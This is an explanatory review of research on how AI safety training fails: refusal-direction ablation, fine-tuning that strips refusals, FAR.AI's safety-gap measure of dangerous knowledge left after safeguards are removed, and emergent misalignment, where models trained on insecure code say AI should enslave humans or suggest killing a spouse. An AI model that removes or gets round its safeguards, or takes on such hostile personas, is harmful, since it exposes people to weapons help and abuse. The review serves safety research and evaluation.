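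Many directions could still belong to one mechanism, because deleting one in an early layer can weaken another in a later layer, even if the two are at right angles. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that keep their strength in every layer when the others are deleted. They found several, each less effective than the last. In a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights, deleting more of them together produced steadily more harmful answers, and deleting four or more worked better than deleting the direction found by the original method. This is good evidence for several partly separate mechanisms, though the researchers used the same target answers to find all the directions, so the mechanisms may be less distinct than they appear.

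Deleting more directions from a model does not always have a larger effect. In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) deleted a single refusal direction in small open-weight models, and compliance with harmful requests rose from 10 to 47 percent. When they deleted a set of four directions instead, compliance stayed at 10 percent.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. It examined 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. These included refusals of dangerous requests, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treated the model as human. Each category had its own direction, and most pairs of directions scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

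Strengthening almost any of these directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The style of the refusals varied by direction. For example, one direction produced short expressions of confusion, while others produced moral judgments or reminders that the model was not human.

In Gemma 2, deleting any single category's own direction removed at most about 14 percent of refusals across the whole set, but deleting what the categories had in common removed 81 percent. Deleting the shared part removed 70 percent in Llama 3 and 87 percent in Qwen. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal has a shared core, along with features specific to particular subjects and styles.

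Refusal is therefore not literally one direction, but a shared core is enough for a simple edit to still be effective. Joad and colleagues caution that models with 70 billion weights or more may have richer or more redundant mechanisms. However, the original experiments included three models of about that size, and the method worked on them too.

The geometric account explains less about the effect of harmless data. Ordinary training could shift the activations for harmful requests away from the refusal direction, as Pandey and colleagues proposed. But in the experiments on refusal directions, researchers edited finished models and did not track the directions during harmless fine-tuning. They could test the idea by measuring how strongly harmful requests activate the shared core before and after such training. If refusals became rarer while this activation stayed the same, something else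 would have to be the cause.

### What new training does to old training

A simpler explanation for why harmless data erodes safety training is forgetting, in which learning one thing overwrites another. On this view, a model fine-tuned on legal contracts loses some of its refusals because it is no longer being trained on them.

If forgetting is the cause, longer training should do more damage, and mixing some refusals into the new data should help. But forgetting doesn't by itself explain why the model loses its refusals first, while its general ability barely changes. Possibly refusals are the easiest thing to overwrite because a model learns them late and from relatively little data. That still wouldn't explain why training on chat summaries raised Llama 2's compliance rate to 23 percent, while training on mathematics problems raised it to only 3 percent.

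*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* attributes these differences to how closely the training examples resemble each other. The experiments began with groups of 100 similar, harmless examples, many of them requests for lists. Training the Llama 2 chat model on one such group raised its score for harmful answers from zero to 56 percent, and a group from another collection raised it to 69 percent. A hundred openly harmful examples raised it to 75 percent. The proposed explanation is overfitting, in which a model adapts so closely to a narrow set of examples that it loses more general habits.

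These effects are far larger than the one-to-three-point increases that Pandey and colleagues measured. Both the tests and the data were different. A typical business dataset is more varied than a group of examples picked for their resemblance, so it may push the model less consistently in any one direction. The opening-words account could also explain the result. Answers to similar questions probably start in similar ways, and 100 of them would give the model a lot of practice at one compliant opening. Comparing groups with similar subjects but different openings would help separate the two explanations.

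*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* tested, in its main experiment, whether safety training holds up differently depending on how closely the later training data resembles the original safety data. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers started from a Llama 2 base model and gave it their own instruction and safety training. They chose safety examples that were either very similar or very dissimilar to the data they planned to use later. After the later training, the models trained on similar safety data gave harmful answers more often than those trained on dissimilar data, by up to about 10 percentage points.

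This is the opposite of what simple forgetting might suggest, since training on related material should refresh what a model has already learned. The proposed explanation is that safety training on a narrow range of examples produces narrow refusals, which later training in the same range can easily disturb. The evidence is still modest. Choosing safety examples by similarity may also make them less varied, which could weaken refusals whatever training came next. The explanation would be more convincing if the safety data that held up worst against one kind of later training held up best against another.

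### Refusal and knowledge

These accounts differ on where refusals are fragile, but they share the assumption that a model learns to refuse separately from learning about the subjects it refuses to discuss. Ten examples are too few to teach a model chemistry or hacking, but they can change how it responds to questions about those subjects.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. The research it cites for this is about reasoning, so extending the claim to safety is an inference. An experiment by Lee and colleagues, which Arditi and colleagues cite, provides more direct evidence. They trained a model to be less toxic, then found that the training had not removed the toxic behaviour, because they could reverse the change by rescaling a small number of weights.

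Safety training seems to strengthen a weak tendency to refuse that models acquire in pretraining, rather than create refusal from nothing. Base models can complete a refusal when someone starts it for them, and Joad and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues showing that base models refuse some requests unaided.

Isaac and Gervais found that skill and refusal changed largely independently in a small test of three Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. Deleting one refusal direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 10 to 47 percent, but raised the average score on defensive security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, only from 0.46 to 0.50. Training an adapter on security tasks raised that score to 0.87, while compliance with harmful requests rose only from 10 to 13 percent. Each model received only ten harmful requests, however, so the increase in compliance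 after deletion amounts to 11 more replies out of 30.

Refusal is probably not completely separate from a model's ordinary abilities. Isaac and Gervais cite an experiment in which changing features related to refusal also reduced those abilities, which suggests that the two share some mechanisms. The losses on TruthfulQA could be another sign. But Wollschläger and colleagues reduced those losses by an average of 40 percent by choosing directions more precisely, so a good part of the damage came from imprecise editing.

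A model would be stronger evidence against the shared assumption if it had learned dangerous material in pretraining, received ordinary safety training, and then lost that knowledge whenever anyone removed its refusals. The loss would have to occur with several different removal methods, because a single clumsy method can damage any model. It would also have to appear in tests of the dangerous subject itself. Most evidence that knowledge survives comes from general tests, and a steady score in school mathematics is weak evidence that a model still knows how to make a nerve agent.

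The assumption would also be doubtful if a model whose refusals had been removed needed extensive new training in a subject before it could answer as well as an equivalent model that had never learned to refuse. A model whose developer filtered the dangerous material out of the pretraining data would not be a counterexample, because it would never have learned that material in the first place.

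## How large is the gap between a safeguarded model and the same model without safeguards?

The gap is large in models that refuse reliably, because removing their safeguards exposes nearly all of their dangerous knowledge. As released, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered almost none of 283 questions about biological weapons. After researchers deleted its refusal direction, it answered 98 percent of them, and its score on a test of related biology went from 73 to 74 percent. The gap is smaller in models that refuse less reliably, since they were already giving many of the answers.

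These figures come from *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a study and software package that the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI released in July 2025. Unlike most studies of safeguard removal, it tested models' knowledge of the dangerous subjects themselves.

### How FAR.AI measures the gap

A model can help with a weapon only if it agrees to answer and knows the subject. FAR.AI calls the combination effective dangerous capability, meaning a model's ability to give accurate, usable instructions in reply to harmful requests. The direct way to measure it would be to ask realistic dangerous questions and compare the replies with answers from experts. FAR.AI knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself help an attacker. The toolkit therefore measures willingness and knowledge separately and multiplies them:

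effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

safety gap = effective dangerous capability after removal − effective dangerous capability before removal

To measure compliance, FAR.AI had a language model write questions about weapons and attacks, then discarded any that a safety filter classified as harmless. This left 283 questions on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks. Another model judged whether each reply complied.

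The accuracy scores come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover background knowledge and are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The toolkit also keeps refusals out of the score by taking whichever of A, B, C and D the model rates most likely as the first token of its answer, even if the model would have begun with an apology.

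FAR.AI tested five sizes of Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion weights, and five sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion. It removed the safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers and, separately, by refusal ablation. Ablation failed on the smallest Qwen, and FAR.AI could not produce a good ablated version of the largest Llama with the hardware it had.

### What removal changed

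FAR.AI summarises the change in compliance as a rise from typically under 5 percent to as much as 95 percent. The individual results for refusal ablation go slightly higher. The low starting figure fits most of the Llama models but not Qwen, as the biology results show. The gaps in the last column follow from the published rates:

| Model (billions of weights) | Compliance before, percent | Compliance after ablation, percent | Accuracy before, percent | Accuracy after ablation, percent | Safety gap |
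|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1) | 2 | 67 | 57 | 56 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 3 | 85 | 66 | 66 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 0 | 98 | 73 | 74 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | 18 | 99 | 82 | 82 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5) | 75 | 92 | 67 | 65 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 43 | 99 | 75 | 74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32) | 20 | 100 | 81 | 81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72) | 21 | 98 | 84 | 84 | 0.65 |

Accuracy in biology rose with model size, from about 55 percent in the smallest Llama to 85 percent in the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. This supports the view that refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in place.

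*The Safety Gap Toolkit* concludes that the gap widens as models grow, which is broadly right, though the growth is not steady. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights has a smaller gap than the 8-billion-weight model because it answered 18 percent of the questions before anyone tampered with it. The earlier Llama 3.1 of the same size answered 39 percent and has a gap of only 0.50. Effective dangerous capability after the safeguards are removed does rise at every step among the Llama models in the table, from 0.38 to 0.81.

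Knowledge accounts for only part of that rise. Ablation also worked better on the larger Llama models, raising compliance to 67 percent in the smallest and to at least 98 percent in the two largest tested. In the Qwen family, the gap widens mainly because the larger models refuse more before ablation.

The safety gap can be negative when a model has few safeguards to remove. The smallest Qwen answered 74 percent of the biology questions as released and 51 percent after harmful fine-tuning. Its accuracy also fell, from 51 to 45 percent, so its safety gap is about −0.15. The fine-tuning seems to have damaged the model's abilities more than it weakened its safeguards.

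A large gap is not necessarily worse than a small one. A model that never refuses has a gap of zero, yet anyone can use everything it knows. A model's score after its safeguards are removed is the better guide to the danger, and the gap shows how much testing the released version would understate that danger.

The two removal methods also affect a model's ordinary answers differently. FAR.AI asked each model 100 trivia questions and had another model rate the replies. Fine-tuning typically lowered quality by 10 to 30 percentage points, although the 405-billion-weight Llama lost only 5 points after harmful training. Refusal ablation lowered the Llama models' quality by at most 2 points. The multiple-choice scores did not show this difference.

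FAR.AI also tried to imitate an accidental loss of safeguards by fine-tuning on examples with only safe answers, many of them refusals. The 8-billion-weight Llama's compliance with the biology questions rose from zero to 74 percent after training on 50 examples, and to 86 percent after 1,000. Pandey and colleagues found that harmless data had a far smaller effect on the same model. The toolkit tunes its training settings automatically, and a business with gentler settings might lose less of the model's safeguards.

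### A worked example, with and without guessing

Two hypothetical models, one small and one large, illustrate the formula. Both answer 5 percent of harmful requests before their safeguards are removed and 95 percent afterward. The small model scores 55 percent on the knowledge test and the large one 85 percent, and removing the safeguards changes neither score.

Small model: 0.55 × 0.95 − 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.495

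Large model: 0.85 × 0.95 − 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.765

The large model's gap is about one and a half times the small model's. But a multiple-choice test with four options gives 25 percent to someone who knows nothing and guesses. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy will be *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Working backwards, *k* = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75. This gives 0.40 for the small model and 0.80 for the large one, and the gaps become:

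Small model: 0.40 × 0.95 − 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.36

Large model: 0.80 × 0.95 − 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.72

The correction shrinks both gaps, but it shrinks the small model's much more, so the large model's gap is now twice the small model's. The uncorrected formula makes small models look more dangerous than they are and understates how quickly the gap grows with model size. A model that knew no biology would get an uncorrected gap of 0.225 just by becoming willing to answer, but a corrected gap of zero.

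The correction is imperfect because few wrong answers are pure guesses. A model that can rule out two of the four options will guess correctly half the time, so the corrected score will overstate how many answers it knows.

### What the number leaves out

Multiplying the two rates to get the share of questions a model answers correctly assumes that whether it refuses is independent of whether it knows the answer. That may not be true, since developers could have trained the model most heavily to refuse on the subjects it knows best.

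The overlap between compliance and accuracy matters less when compliance is close to 0 or 100 percent. After ablation, the 8-billion-weight Llama had 98 percent compliance and 74 percent accuracy. If both rates applied to the same questions, between 72 and 74 percent of its answers would be willing and correct. The problem is serious for a model like the 7-billion-weight Qwen, which complied with 43 percent of requests before removal and scored 75 percent for accuracy. Under the same assumption, the share of willing and correct answers could be anywhere from 18 to 43 percent. The formula gives a safety gap of 0.41 for this model, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.30 to 0.56.

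A bigger difficulty is that the two rates come from different questions. Willingness is measured on openly dangerous requests, and knowledge on harmless ones. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* acknowledges that the measure will be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. Picking the true statement about a virus from a list of four is also much easier than working out why an experiment failed. The formula also leaves out the quality of the writing. After harmful fine-tuning, the 8-billion-weight Llama lost 23 points on the trivia questions, but its knowledge score stayed at 73 percent.

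The models tested also limit the conclusions. FAR.AI studied only two families, and neither had safeguards designed to survive tampering. The largest Llama already scored 85 percent in biology, so a much more capable model could not score much higher, even if it could give far better practical help.

### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

FAR.AI's method reveals the knowledge already in a model, but a determined attacker could also add more through training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model. They did the work at OpenAI before the company released the weights, and the results contributed to its decision to release them.

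The team imagined an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero while preserving its general ability. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking.

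The released model scored zero on long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer them. The trained model scored above the experts' roughly 20 percent. Most of the improvement in biology came from the loss of refusals and from web browsing. The model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, a practical skill that multiple-choice tests can miss, even though the team had added training aimed at that weakness.

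Wallace and colleagues also compared the trained gpt-oss with OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the two models were about equal on average.

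The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. Without hints, every version failed all the simulated networks. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. It usually failed at general skills, such as managing time and using software tools.

OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring result, but it also had better training methods than most attackers would have. The stronger reason for caution is that an attacker might get further than Wallace and colleagues, who used fairly small training sets and simple tools and did not try training the model on more scientific text. However, the team probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to the existing risk, because it did not give the other open-weight models in its comparison the same harmful training.

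The AI company Thinking Machines ran a similar test on two models it released in 2026, Inkling and Inkling-Small. In its post *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company says it fine-tuned both to comply with harmful requests and then tested them on weapons and cyberattacks. It found that they gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models could give. The post gives no scores, so outsiders cannot tell how close the result was.

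Both companies relied mainly on this comparison with models that people could already download. The comparison is sensible for a single release, but each model in a long series could be only slightly more dangerous than the one before, and the last could still be very dangerous. Wallace and colleagues make this point themselves and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk. Thinking Machines likewise calls a finding of no added capability important but not sufficient.

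Government testers have published less about models with their safeguards removed. In July 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released that June. CAISI tested it only with its trained refusals in place, and describes the misuse results as a lower bound because people can remove those refusals.

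Even with its refusals intact, GLM-5.2 did not refuse consistently. It refused most of the openly malicious questions about hacking, but never refused on ten tasks that required it to develop a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw). It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison. CAISI's biology test measured whether the answers were detailed, not whether they were correct, so it can't be used to measure a safety gap.

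Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the next model to lead the open-weight field. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American institutes, tested its cyber skills in July, before Moonshot released the weights. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a test of exploit development, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to run code of its own choosing, but it failed in all 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average.

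The safety gap in these models may therefore be close to zero for exploit development, as it was in gpt-oss. Removing refusals adds little when the model already attempts the task with its safeguards in place, so the danger depends mostly on how capable the released model is.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models are still more capable than open-weight ones. When a closed model gains a new capability, that capability therefore becomes available with safeguards that anyone can remove only after an open-weight model catches up.

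Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its previous estimate was three months and about 7 points.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber skills. The gap was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it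 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The institute considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and the networks had no active defenders.

AISI also found that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of the short tasks, but a few retries got past the refusals. Open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

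A newer estimate, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, put the cyber lag at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The lag has not necessarily grown since July, because the two organisations use different tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones that developers cannot see, and found that the public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the lag, because people often run them on open models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse.

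All these estimates describe models largely as their developers released them. AISI did not try to improve the open models before testing them and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them, so a skilled group that trained one further could shorten the lag. The average is also a poor guide to sudden advances. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat them.

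## Does training one bad habit change the rest of a model's behaviour?

It can, and researchers call this emergent misalignment, though they still disagree about its cause. The effect varies widely. Some models barely change, and even a badly affected model often answers normally.

### The insecure-code experiment

The first results appeared in February 2025, and a fuller account followed in *Nature* in January 2026. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In each example, a user asked for help with code and received code with a security flaw, without comment or warning. The requests never mentioned security. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned model did so more than 80 percent of the time on new tasks.

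The team then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, how to make money quickly, and what to do when bored. The original GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer, but the fine-tuned version gave one 20 percent of the time. It claimed that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and told a user fed up with their husband to consider having him killed. GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave misaligned answers about half the time, while weaker models hardly ever did.

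A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm and for coherence, and the team discarded incoherent answers, so the rates exclude gibberish. The rates depend heavily on the questions, which the team had selected. A referee for *Nature* noted that on 48 further questions, fixed in advance, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3 percent of the time or less. Betley and colleagues replied with much higher rates for GPT-4.1 on the same questions.

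They also trained three kinds of comparison model. One learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code, but in its training examples the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. None of them developed similar behaviour. The third comparison is the most informative because it shows that training on the insecure code alone isn't enough to cause the effect.

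Training on data other than code can also cause broader misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 number sequences generated by a model that had been instructed to be evil, after removing those instructions from the data. Many of the sequences contained numbers with ugly associations, such as 666. The resulting models gave misaligned answers, most often when a question had the same layout as the training data. Similarly, models trained on insecure code misbehaved more when they had to answer in the form of code. Some of these models had seemed unaffected in ordinary conversation, so a safety test in plain prose could miss the problem.

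### Is this the same as losing refusals?

Unlike safeguard removal, emergent misalignment makes a model give harmful answers to harmless requests. When Betley and colleagues compared the two, models trained to write insecure code still typically refused explicitly harmful requests. Models trained to comply with such requests did so, but they didn't give hostile answers in other conversations.

In the peer-review file published with *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, one referee doubted that broad misalignment and the loss of refusal were separate phenomena, and suspected that the training merely undid the model's earlier safety training. Arditi and colleagues had already found a refusal direction that works across subjects, so the referee didn't find it surprising that a narrow dataset could make a model unlearn refusal everywhere.

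Betley and colleagues replied that this was a misunderstanding. They argued that refusals protect the public from people who misuse a model, whereas their models produced harmful content for people who had asked for nothing harmful. They also noted that the effect occurs in models with no safety training to undo. A base model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers even more often than its safety-trained counterpart. But the base model answered everything in code, so the team had to embed the questions in a programming task, which makes it harder to separate the trained habit from the broader effect. Clearer evidence comes from OpenAI's researchers, who used ordinary conversation to test a version of GPT-4o without safety training.

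The strongest part of the reply is the comparison with the compliant models. If hostility came from lost refusals, the models that had lost the most refusals should have been the most hostile, and they weren't. Later measurements support this. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets chosen to cause emergent misalignment. The average refusal rate changed by at most about six percentage points, and in three of the models it rose. Of the eight kinds of bad behaviour they measured, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons increased least overall.

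The reply shows that the two failures look different from outside and that a tester needs to check for both, but it doesn't rule out that they share some internal mechanisms. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) connects the effect with training a model to stop refusing in a narrow area, which is close to what the referee had in mind.

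### Why the damage spreads

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2025 that bad training data strengthens a kind of character that the model can already imitate. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into many features, each tending to respond to a recognisable kind of text. According to Betley and colleagues, training on tasks such as insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which then became active on unrelated questions. Other features involved in the effect responded to satire and sarcastic advice.

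If the persona explanation is right, different kinds of bad data should strengthen the same features, and suppressing those features should make the model behave better. The OpenAI team could indeed make models more or less misaligned by adjusting those features.

Another explanation is that general misbehaviour is easier to learn than misbehaviour on one subject. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn either, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. Their research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, explains that to get the narrow version they had to penalise the model for changing its behaviour on other subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. A reader commenting on the update suggested that the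 narrow version is harder to learn because the model must also learn when to misbehave, whereas a change of personality applies to every input.

This account predicts broad damage unless something in the training preserves the rest of the model's behaviour. Good examples from other subjects should therefore keep the damage narrow. But the account doesn't explain why the easy solution should involve praising Nazis, so it may be incomplete without the persona explanation.

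Betley and colleagues hypothesised that a model picks up the intent behind the answers it learns from. An assistant that slips a flaw into somebody's code without telling them is acting maliciously, while one that supplies flawed code requested for a class is being helpful. This predicts the result of the open-request comparison. It also predicts that subtle errors do more harm than blatant ones, because they look more like deceit. The OpenAI team found that subtle errors did slightly more harm.

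The sceptical referee suggested that the result of the open-request comparison could be explained without the model inferring anybody's intent. Words about teaching might simply be a strong, harmless cue that keeps the model's behaviour in its usual range. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would keep the harmless wording but make it clear that the assistant was still deceiving the user. If the model turned hostile anyway, that would strongly support the intent explanation.

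#### Closeness to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that bad behaviour spreads through ordinary generalisation and that the spread can be predicted before training. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and measured how far each one lay from the centre of the bad training data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that centre tended to draw more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking, compared with about −0.07 before fine-tuning.

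That figure probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers averaged the harm scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result for the model layer with the strongest correlation, so predicting a single answer would be much harder. Their judge model's ratings also correlated only moderately (0.60) with human ratings. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a model's activations before the training could predict which questions would get misaligned answers afterwards.

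Format matters more than the persona explanation would suggest. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the misalignment rate fell by an average of 52.5 percent. Unlike in fine-tuned models, the harmfulness of answers from models that were only instructed to act evil had almost no consistent relationship with distance from the training data.

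Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. In one model, the direction associated with misalignment after training on bad medical advice closely matched the direction after training on bad financial advice (a similarity of 0.77 out of 1), but was almost unrelated to the direction from insecure code (−0.04). Deleting the medical direction from the model trained on bad medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while deleting the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3 percent.

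These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that one evil character, or one direction, explains every case. They are weaker evidence against the idea that a model has several related characters, each appearing mainly in situations that resemble its training. Li, Dai and colleagues also tested a simpler kind of direction than the features OpenAI found, so they haven't shown that those features fail to carry over from one dataset to another.

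### When the effect appears

Earlier studies mostly varied the subject of the bad data, such as medicine or finance. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (May 2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also varied the task. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising) to make 12 datasets of 4,100 bad answers each. They then fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion weights on one dataset at a time and tested each resulting model on all 12 combinations.

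Misalignment spread easily from one subject to another, but less easily from one task to another. It was usually strongest when the test used the same task as the training, whatever the subject. Training on advice also caused strong misalignment in tutoring, and vice versa, possibly because both involve telling somebody what to do.

The training task also influenced how much damage the model suffered overall. These are the average rates of misaligned answers over all 12 combinations, after training on each task:

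| Task in the bad training data | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights (percent) | Olmo 3, 7 billion weights (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 69 | 63 |
| Advice | 60 | 52 |
| Criticism | 57 | 47 |
| Summaries | 23 | 24 |

Changing the subject made little difference by comparison. Olmo's averages for medicine, sports and finance all fell between 45 and 48 percent. These rates are much higher than the 20 percent for GPT-4o partly because the tests include the combination each model was trained on and others very like it, so they count some behaviour that isn't emergent, such as bad medical advice from a model trained to give it.

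Some questions also give a model more room to answer harmfully than others. A model asked about a risky investment can recommend something plausible but ruinous, whereas a model asked to summarise a passage of mathematics can do very little harm. In Askin and colleagues' tests, questions with more room for harm drew more misaligned answers, which helps to explain why the same model can seem dangerous on one set of questions and harmless on another.

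The team also built a miniature version of the problem by training a small model from scratch on an invented language. Every task had two valid answers, and the researchers arbitrarily called one "misaligned". They first trained the model to prefer the other answer, then reversed the preference for one task in one subject area. The reversal carried over to the same task in all five areas, raising the rate of "misaligned" answers by 84 to 93 percentage points. It also spread to some related tasks, raising the rate on one of them by 59 to 78 points, but it hardly affected a task with a different structure.

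No answer in this language is good or evil, so a toxic persona can't have caused the spread. A more likely cause is that similar tasks share computation. But because the language has no harmful content, the experiment can't show why a real model becomes hostile. In large models, shared computation might determine which tasks the damage spreads to, and associations learned from human writing might determine what form it takes.

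#### Some models hardly change

To compare models, Domingues and colleagues measured how far each kind of bad behaviour rose as a share of the room it had left to rise:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives people in 60 percent of its answers before training and 80 percent afterwards, the shift is 0.20 ÷ 0.40, or 0.5. Averaged over all the behaviours and datasets, the shift was 0.565 for Ministral 3 (14 billion weights), 0.306 for Llama 3.3 (70 billion), 0.079 for Gemma 4 (31 billion) and 0.001 for Qwen 3.8 (27 billion). The Ministral figure may be too high, because the model also lost almost seven points of general ability. The Qwen result may reflect an unusual design in which the adapter reached only part of the network, so it isn't good evidence that the model is immune.

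Training on insecure code had little effect in this comparison. None of the eight models gave misaligned answers to the original eight questions afterwards, but the broader tests found more discrimination, which a developer using only the original questions would have missed.

Researchers also disagree about whether larger models are more susceptible. Betley and colleagues saw the effect more often in more capable models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. Only two of its 12 open models showed a consistent effect, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, and their most affected model had 14 billion weights. Nobody can yet predict a model's susceptibility from its size, because the studies used different datasets, questions and training methods, and Domingues and colleagues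 trained each model only once on each dataset.

### Can good training reverse it?

In the cases tested so far, training one bad habit usually does change the rest of a model's behaviour. Askin and colleagues took models they had misaligned with each of 12 datasets and retrained them on good answers from each of the 12 combinations of subject and task. They then asked every model 240 questions on 29 subjects, four times each. Most of the 144 pairings reduced misaligned answers to nearly zero, even when the good data came from a different subject and task. Training on the outputs of a well-behaved model also worked.

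One round of this retraining used 4,100 good answers, as many as the bad ones, and the OpenAI team reported large improvements from a smaller set of harmless examples. This damage therefore looks easier to repair than lost refusals, at least in models that had extensive safety training beforehand.

Adjusting a model's activations while it runs is less effective. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent. Two ways of steering it back towards honesty lowered the rate only to 24.2 and 20.8 percent.

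Stopping the training early might avoid the problem, but the evidence conflicts. Betley and colleagues tested a 32-billion-weight Qwen model every ten steps and found that it was still improving at the narrow task after misalignment had begun to grow, so they concluded that early stopping wouldn't be a simple remedy. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models master the task first, and that stopping early usually prevents the misalignment while keeping more than 90 percent of task performance. Both findings allow a developer to stop before most of the damage, and they differ mainly on how much of the task the model will have learned by then.

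Passing a test after the repair doesn't prove that the repair worked. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues showing that some remedies only hide the effect. The repaired models passed the standard questions but misbehaved when the conversation contained certain cues.

### How useful is this to an attacker?

Somebody who wants help with a weapon or a cyberattack gains very little from emergent misalignment, because the model will probably still refuse. Removing the model's safeguards is cheaper and far more reliable.

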